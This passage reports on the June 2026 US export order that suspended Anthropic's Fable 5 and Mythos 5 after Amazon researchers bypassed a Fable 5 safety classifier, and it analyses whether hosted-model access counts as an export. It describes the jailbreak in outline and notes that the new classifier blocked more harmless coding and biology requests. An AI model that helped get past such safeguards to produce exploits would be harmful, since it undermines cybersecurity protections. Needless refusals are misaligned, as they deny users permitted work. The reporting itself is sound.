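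Google's release notes record Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Microsoft kept promoting the other Claude models, and on 29 June it announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasted this release with the two models that customers still could not use.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services the next day and to the three clouds "as quickly as possible". The model was back on Bedrock by 1 July, when a writer for Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, tested it there (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Zheng's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (2026) announced that Vercel had also restored the model that day on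 its AI Gateway, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

| Platform | Launch | Withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 9 June | 12 June | 1 July |
| AWS | 9 June | 12 June, in AWS's own notice | 1 July on Bedrock, from Classmethod's test |
| Google Cloud | 9 June | 12 June, from Anthropic's statement | After 30 June, exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | 9 June | 12 June, from Anthropic's statement | After 30 June, exact date unclear |

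Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. This may explain why the model returned to the cloud platforms after it returned to Anthropic's own service. Anthropic could update its own servers directly, but on Bedrock it presumably had to send the new version to Amazon, which then had to install it.

### What a cloud provider cannot withdraw

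Amazon cannot access the copies of Fable 5 that run on Google Cloud or Foundry, or close customer accounts on those platforms. Only Anthropic, or a government giving orders to Anthropic or to all the distributors, could stop every hosted copy.

A cloud provider cannot recall weights that anyone can download. In July 2026 Google announced that it would retire its hosted versions of 16 open models on 21 October, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Customers had to stop using the hosted versions, but anyone who had the weights could still run the models on their own computers or on machines rented from another company.

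## How Amazon's report led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn three days after their release. Public statements and two Commerce Department letters establish the main dates. Accounts of what Amazon, Anthropic and the government said to one another during those three days come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, many of whom were defending a side.

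| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic's announcements |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers get past a Fable 5 safeguard | Anthropic's account, and outside experts' comments on Amazon's report |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells senior officials | Unnamed sources; Amazon has not confirmed it |
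| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss Fable 5 | Unnamed officials |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce Department letter reaches Anthropic | Anthropic's statement; reporters saw the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Reporters saw the letter |
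| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Public statements by both sides |
| 1 July | Fable 5 begins to return | Anthropic's announcement |

### The release and Amazon's finding

Anthropic had introduced the Mythos line in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. The companies were meant to fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first partners, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

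Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards so that Anthropic could sell it to everyone. Anyone who bypassed all of them would in effect have Mythos 5, so officials took a jailbreak of Fable 5 more seriously than they might have taken one of an ordinary chatbot.

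According to Anthropic, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that narrow ones would probably be found.

It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that officials had explicitly approved the release. Neither report cites a supporting document.

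Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. They found prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, even though its safeguards should have prevented this. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Outside experts who commented on Amazon's report were not alarmed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had agreed on. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a comment relayed by GeekWire, that the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

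Amazon seems to have told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and place this before Jassy's conversations with officials. They don't say when Amazon gave the notice, and they name no source. Anthropic did not mention Amazon in its statement of 12 June, but wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be behind the order. Even if Amazon did warn Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government knew.

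### From Jassy's call to the withdrawal

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the finding with officials on Thursday 11 June. According to early reports, Amazon called the administration to share it. But two people familiar with Amazon later told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought it up during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

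Jassy spoke the same day to Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of what AI-assisted attacks could do to the financial system. According to the same sources, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe their concerns.

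On Friday morning Bessent met national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials to decide on a response. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, learned of the meeting from unnamed officials and heard two versions of what happened next. Officials said they had tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and were told he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime.

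The accounts also differ on how long Anthropic had to act. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours, starting early Friday, trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

Amodei eventually spoke to about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also told officials that other models could do the same things. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and felt it had "proof".

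The 90 minutes ended at about 2:30 pm, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived nearly three hours later. He set no end date for the licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a type of danger that export law covers but gave no evidence that Fable 5 had created it.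 Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details.

According to some press accounts, the letter cited the jailbreak. But neither agency mentioned it when describing the text, and Anthropic presented the jailbreak only as its own understanding of the government's concern. The evidence linking Amazon's report to the order therefore comes more from officials' statements surrounding the letter than from the letter itself.

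Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used that power before, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers hosted models. Anthropic complied with the order the same evening. Amazon also lost the use of the models in the withdrawal, and a spokesperson confirmed to the Miami Herald that AWS was affected.

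### Where the accounts differ

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI and crypto czar, gave his account on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Amazon's only public comment was that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

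| Question | Anthropic | David Sacks | Other officials | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government ask Amazon for feedback? | No public position | A partner came forward | Jassy raised concerns | An unnamed source says yes |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem? | A source close to it says no | Yes, Amodei refused | Its first answer was no | No public position |
| Was there a link to China? | Officials did not raise it in the jailbreak talks | A Mythos user had suspected ties | A Mythos user had suspected ties | No public position |
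| How serious was the bypass? | Narrow and minor | Serious but easy to resolve | A national security threat | Serious enough for Jassy to raise, according to unnamed sources |

#### Whether the government asked

A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. This conflicts with the idea that Amazon came forward on its own, but both accounts could be partly true. Jassy may have first mentioned the finding unprompted, then described it to Bessent at the officials' suggestion.

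Officials may also have asked several companies what they thought of Fable 5. That would help explain why at least five others called within hours of Amazon, though there are no reports of such a request.

Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether the researchers were testing at the White House's request or on their own initiative. Even a request for feedback would not mean that officials had asked Amazon to look for a jailbreak.

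#### Whether Anthropic refused

Nobody disputes that Anthropic kept both models running until the letter came, or that Amodei told officials the bypass was not a serious risk. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

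Officials had apparently demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic could hardly have fixed it that afternoon, because the eventual repair required training a new safety classifier, and Fable 5 did not return until 19 days after the letter. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic could meet it only by withdrawing the models. It clearly declined to do that voluntarily. The evidence that it also refused to work on a repair comes only from the administration's side.

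#### Whether a China-linked group used the method

This claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He wrote that it was unclear which group it was or how it had gained access. The next day, Nolan wrote that Albergotti had reported that such a group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Albergotti had not written this.

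Later reports pointed to SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had received Mythos through Project Glasswing. American officials suspected it of ties to China. SK Telecom's parent group has large business interests there and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denied any link. Anthropic ended the company's access after the White House told it to.

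According to a source close to Anthropic, officials made that request several weeks before the order. Fable 5 had not yet been released. SK Telecom had received Mythos openly, as a partner, and would have had no use for a way around the safeguards on an unreleased model. Its case therefore explains why officials were worried about China, but it is not evidence that anyone used Amazon's method.

### What the bypass could do

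Anthropic's description of the finding changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had also produced the exploit demonstration. An exploit is more useful to an attacker than a list of flaws, so the later account makes the finding look somewhat more serious, though still limited to one case.

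During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic then asked eight models to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all succeeded. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

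These results are strong evidence that Amazon had not uncovered a new kind of danger. An order to keep Fable 5 from foreigners could not keep this particular exploit from China if a Chinese model could already write it.

The tests have limits. Anthropic ran them itself while trying to get its products back, and its account gives no detail on how much guidance the other models received, which matters because reproducing a known exploit is easier than discovering one. The tests also compared the other models only against what Amazon's researchers obtained, while officials were worried about what someone else might obtain by using the same method on harder targets. Anthropic responds that the technique did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos, but the eight reproductions are not enough to prove a claim that broad.

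The disagreement is partly about what Fable 5's safeguards were for. Anthropic's classifiers allow clearly harmless requests and block clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker could therefore get past the classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous.

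Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this minor category, and describes what Amazon's method unlocked as routine defensive work. But it also uses finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, because both attackers and defenders do it. By Anthropic's own classification, the safeguard failed to block something it was meant to stop, even if the result did little harm. Officials could reasonably want the safeguard repaired, but cutting off every foreign user is much harder to justify on the same evidence.

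#### The new classifier

The new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close contact with the government, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would handle another.

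The improved classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. If the insurer's programmers ask Fable 5 to find a fault in their claims software and the classifier flags the request, they receive a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model now refused basic biology questions.

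The new classifier restored a barrier around Fable 5, but it probably did little to reduce the total help available to hackers, because Opus 4.8 and other models could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of their view and includes no test scores. If it is accurate, government specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had got past, while their own department was treating the model as too risky for any foreigner to use.

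### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, partly because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model.

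By Thursday the two sides were discussing a shared method for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous, which was more achievable. Anthropic later began drafting such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

#### The partial return of Mythos 5

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

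Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use it.

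#### What Anthropic promised

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic published a set of commitments the same day:

- **Early access.** Government partners will get to test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before general release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
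- **Warnings.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the government. It will share new safeguards for testing, and its reports on hostile users before it publishes them.
- **Research.** It will set up teams for joint work on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards.** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

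Anthropic also promised to monitor around the clock the main channels where people report jailbreaks, and to immediately start working on countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit what they find in Fable 5.

Anthropic's promise to warn the government matters most for a case like Amazon's. Officials should now hear about a significant jailbreak from Anthropic at about the same time as they hear from the partner that found it. But Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks are significant. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so the promise might not have led it to warn officials in June.

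None of these commitments includes a check on users' nationality, so the government lifted the order without Anthropic building a way to comply. Anthropic describes the commitments as voluntary, and some continue work it was already doing with government testers. It still had strong reasons to honour them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

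### How far Amazon's report caused the order

The timing is the best evidence that Amazon's report mattered. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, senior officials met on Friday morning, and the letter went out that afternoon. Sacks described the partner's jailbreak as the start of the dispute, and Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The two sides agree on little else, so their agreement here is persuasive.

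Officials were already considering export controls before this. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. It did not identify them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls, as SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* relays. SK Telecom turned out to be one of the additional organisations. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

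Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* urged some caution about this account because Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. A story in which Amazon only provided the final trigger is convenient for Amazon. But the White House gave Axios a similar story, and Sacks described the same sequence of events on a podcast that Shortform (2026) summarised. A bigger weakness is that these versions all seem to come from the administration, which had an interest in showing that it had not acted because of one phone call. The source close to Anthropic agreed that officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecom company, but said they had not threatened export controls.

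The order's scope partly supports the administration's version. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had a model with fewer safeguards and so didn't need a jailbreak. Concern about which foreign organisations had Mythos is the better explanation for including it, and also fits the reason Reuters found in the letter, though Lutnick may have included it simply because the two share an underlying model. Officials had wider concerns, including the theft of model weights, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

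Amazon's report probably explains why the government acted on 12 June and against Fable 5. It explains much less about why the government restricted Mythos 5 or chose export controls. Without the report, officials might still have limited foreign access to Mythos eventually, but they would have had little reason to stop a public model three days after its release.

The other companies' warnings make it harder to say how much the order depended on Amazon. If those companies had found separate jailbreaks, the government might have acted without Jassy. If they were passing on what they had heard about Amazon's finding, they added urgency but no new evidence. Amazon's report is the only one that officials are known to have sent to the NSA, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Both facts suggest that Amazon's contribution was the most important.

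It is hard to judge the effect of the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection, and nobody has produced a document that shows one. But several of the same people were involved in Anthropic's relations with the government throughout, and sources described the June talks to Axios as another breakdown in communication with a company officials already found difficult. The dispute may have made officials less willing to accept Amodei's assurances, even if it did not prompt the order.

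Officials also said Anthropic could have prevented the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. The source was defending the decision, but if the claim is right, Amazon's report led only to a demand, and officials issued the export order because they rejected Anthropic's response.

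Jassy had reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about every developer's models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first.

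## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order the same evening, so the Commerce Department did not first have to show that a person who asks Claude a question receives an export. If every answer to a foreigner is an export, Amazon may also be exporting whenever its Bedrock servers send one of those answers, and the department can close a hosted model to most of the world with a single letter.

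### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a machine.

A company needs a licence only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

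1. Do the EAR cover the item? They cover almost everything in the United States and American items abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The main exception is information and software that someone has already published.
2. Does a licence requirement apply? Most requirements depend on a public list of sensitive items and on the country of destination.
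3. Is the company exporting the item? Usually this means sending it out of the United States.

An is-informed letter adds a licence requirement for one company's exports, but it cannot turn something else into an export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule, and the department does not publish them.

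When a company releases technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person in the United States, the deemed export rule treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip designer who shows confidential drawings to a Canadian colleague in Seattle has exported them to Canada.

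US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons under the EAR, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The June order may therefore not have applied to some of the 12 non-citizens among the insurer's claims handlers.

### What Lutnick's letter restricted

According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before any export of the two models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording covers sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign persons, but leaves open whether using a hosted model to answer a customer's question counts as either.

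Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving everyone as long as it kept the weights away from foreigners. But acting on that reading would have been dangerous, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

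The department seems to have counted access to the model as an export. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, he exempted the listed organisations' "foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Those employees would normally query the model without holding its weights, so they would have needed an exemption only if Lutnick thought that querying it was an export.

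### The two legal provisions

Lutnick cited one provision of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and one of the regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.22.

#### Emerging technology

Section 4817 concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a description that naturally fits frontier AI models. It also lets the department impose interim controls by informing a single company.

The difficulty is procedural, because the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies. The text on FindLaw requires that process to include a notice and comment period, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The department could argue that it needed to identify a broad category, such as advanced AI, rather than each model, but it would then have to show that it had done so.

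The department must also consider which countries already face export restrictions and who might use the technology. A ban covering all foreigners, whether they are from Canada or North Korea, is hard to reconcile with that duty.

#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22 is an odder choice. It lets the department require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and countries in two embargo groups, and lists agencies such as Russia's GRU. It defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items that support such an agency.

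Few of the users Lutnick cut off, who included a claims handler in Toronto and a Japanese bank, had any connection with military intelligence agencies such as Russia's GRU. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The department's best reply is that the provision covers diversion as well as direct sales, and applies to the named agencies wherever they operate. A GRU officer could use an account in Paris, and Anthropic could not tell. That is a fair reason to control suspicious-looking accounts. But the provision refers to "specific exports", and the same reasoning would let the department withhold almost any online product from every foreigner.

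The choice also meant that Lutnick was telling Anthropic to apply for a licence it would normally be refused, because the department reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. He eventually removed the requirement. In the 26 June letter, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios.

### The government's strongest case

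Lawyers have had to work out for themselves how the department might defend the order. The strongest version has three premises:

- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the department may control.
- A foreigner who uses them receives that technology, because access releases the model or because the answers are technology themselves.
- Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably separate safe answers from dangerous ones, so the department has to restrict them all.

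#### Whether the department can control the model

It is fairly clear that the Commerce Department did not need an entry for AI models on its control list to apply section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That section applies to any item the EAR cover, including unlisted items.

The Biden administration created an export control classification number, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule behind it. According to Reddie, the Commerce Department does not enforce the entry, although the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still contained a related provision on model weights in April 2026. Even if enforced, the entry would cover only the weights, not access to a hosted model.

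The exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review suggests might exempt Anthropic, looks hard to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". That suits models whose weights anyone can download, but Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy to pass on.

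Another possible limit on export controls is the exemption for "informational materials", which Congress excluded from economic sanctions to protect the free exchange of ideas. Harvard Law Review treats the EAR as having no such limit. But section 4817, which Lutnick cited, forbids the department to use that section against anything the sanctions exemption covers. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

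#### Whether access releases the model

Under the EAR, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or code, or when a foreign person receives it in speech or writing. The bureau explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design.

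The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had already taken a similar view of cloud computing. It advised a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, whereas the June 2026 order in effect required Anthropic to do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is even closer to the Fable 5 case. It concerns a foreign user who sends data to a program on an American server and gets back the processed result. The bureau concluded that this involved no export of software. The claims program in Toronto does much the same thing when it sends a document to Virginia and receives a summary.

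These opinions do not settle the matter. The bureau wrote in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and it had no system like Fable 5 in mind. In 2014 it acknowledged that there "may be export of technology" when people use software in the cloud. The department could use that remark to argue that some of a model's answers are exports, but it does little to show that access to a model always exports the model itself.

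The department might have a stronger argument under a rule on software keys, added in December 2024. Under that rule, a key that lets someone use a program needs the same export authorisation as the program. Customers reach Fable 5 with access keys, so the department could argue that issuing one to a Canadian is like exporting the model to Canada. But the rule seems to be written for licence keys that activate a copy of a program in the user's hands. Applying it to every online account would largely undo the 2014 opinion, and nothing suggests the bureau intended that.

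#### Whether repeated queries change the answer

Someone can partly copy a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The department could therefore argue that letting people use a model eventually gives them the model itself.

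Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code through slow, difficult work. If that possibility does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model one.

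The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States. It helps a user in Toronto less, because sending object code abroad is still an ordinary export. Even for users abroad, distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, and it takes far more questions than an insurer would send to summarise its claims. The risk of distillation would better justify limiting bulk queries than banning single questions.

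#### Whether the answers are technology

A different theory avoids the problem of release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be technology. If Fable 5 sends a customer abroad information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, that information has plainly left the country.

This argument is more promising but covers much less. A summary of an insurance claim for a burst pipe is not "technology" as the EAR defines it. Public information is also exempt, which probably excludes many answers about known software flaws. A new, working exploit is more likely to be covered.

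Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He restricted the models by name and did not identify any controlled items that their answers could help someone build. A ban on all access would also cover answers the models have not yet given, and the bureau's 2016 position on potential access counts against treating those as released.

#### Whether weak safeguards justify a total ban

The department needs its last premise to justify banning every answer when only some are dangerous. Rozenshtein argues that the ban would have to be preventive, justified by the claim that Anthropic's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Amazon's report was evidence for that claim.

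The report's one exploit was thin evidence for a ban on this scale. In Anthropic's tests, other models reproduced it, and the department restricted none of them. How much this matters depends on what export controls are for. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's tests are a strong defence under the first approach but almost irrelevant under the second.

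Hoefer takes the broader approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But that approach would cover nearly every frontier model, so the department would still have to explain why it chose two of them.

A total ban also leaves a gap. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the order did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

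The department has a good claim to control a model's weights, a possible claim to control some of its answers, and a weak claim to control all use of it, which is the claim the June order depended on.

Sanctions law is another possible basis, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but it has the exemption for informational materials and no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The president's emergency order on communications technology is also a candidate, but it deals with foreign products coming into the United States. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single set of powers clearly supports what Lutnick did.

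### Three cases

The theories lead to different results in practice. The table assumes that an order like the one of June 2026 is in force.

| Case | If only weights count | If dangerous answers also count | If all access counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian employee of Anthropic in San Francisco opens the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The insurer's claims handler in Toronto queries Fable 5 | No licence | Licence only for answers containing controlled technology | Licence needed |
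| Amazon copies the weights to a data centre in Stockholm | Licence needed, unless an encryption exception applies | Same | Same |

#### The employee

The department's case is easiest when an employee has access to the model weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. If the employee is a Canadian on a work visa, Anthropic would be exporting the weights to Canada even if they stayed in California.

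Anthropic could comply by blocking that employee's access to the files, since unused permission to open them is only potential access. An employee who only chats with Claude is in the same position as a customer.

A defence lawyer could still argue that the weights are like object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover. Both are long strings of numbers that computers run and people cannot read. But the Biden-era control list classed weights as technology, and a court might well do the same.

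Rozenshtein warns that restricting weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

#### The customer

The bureau's published guidance suggests that no export occurs when the handler is in Toronto, unless the answer itself contains controlled technology. If the same handler moved to the Ohio office on a work visa, the department would have to use the deemed export rule and show a release. The conclusion would probably be the same, but the department's case would be harder to make in Ohio because nothing crosses a border.

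#### The data centre abroad

Amazon did offer Fable 5 from Stockholm when the model launched, and presumably needed a copy of the weights there to do so.

Saving controlled data to a server abroad is an export, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In 2014, the bureau likewise treated placing a program on a foreign server as an export, but it did not treat foreigners' later use of the program there as another export. On that view, moving the weights to a server in Sweden would be an export, but answering a Swede's questions from that server would not be another export.

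An exception covers unclassified files that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, as long as nobody gives an outsider the key or deliberately stores the files in a country under a US arms embargo. It fits an encrypted backup better than a model in use, because Amazon's machines in Stockholm have to decrypt the weights to answer anyone. Amazon could argue that no foreign person ever sees the decrypted file, but it is unclear whether that is enough to meet the exception.

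### Who exports the weights, and whom the order binds

When Anthropic gives Amazon a copy of the model weights inside the United States, neither company exports anything, because the EAR exempt domestic transfers between American companies. The export happens when someone sends that copy to Sweden.

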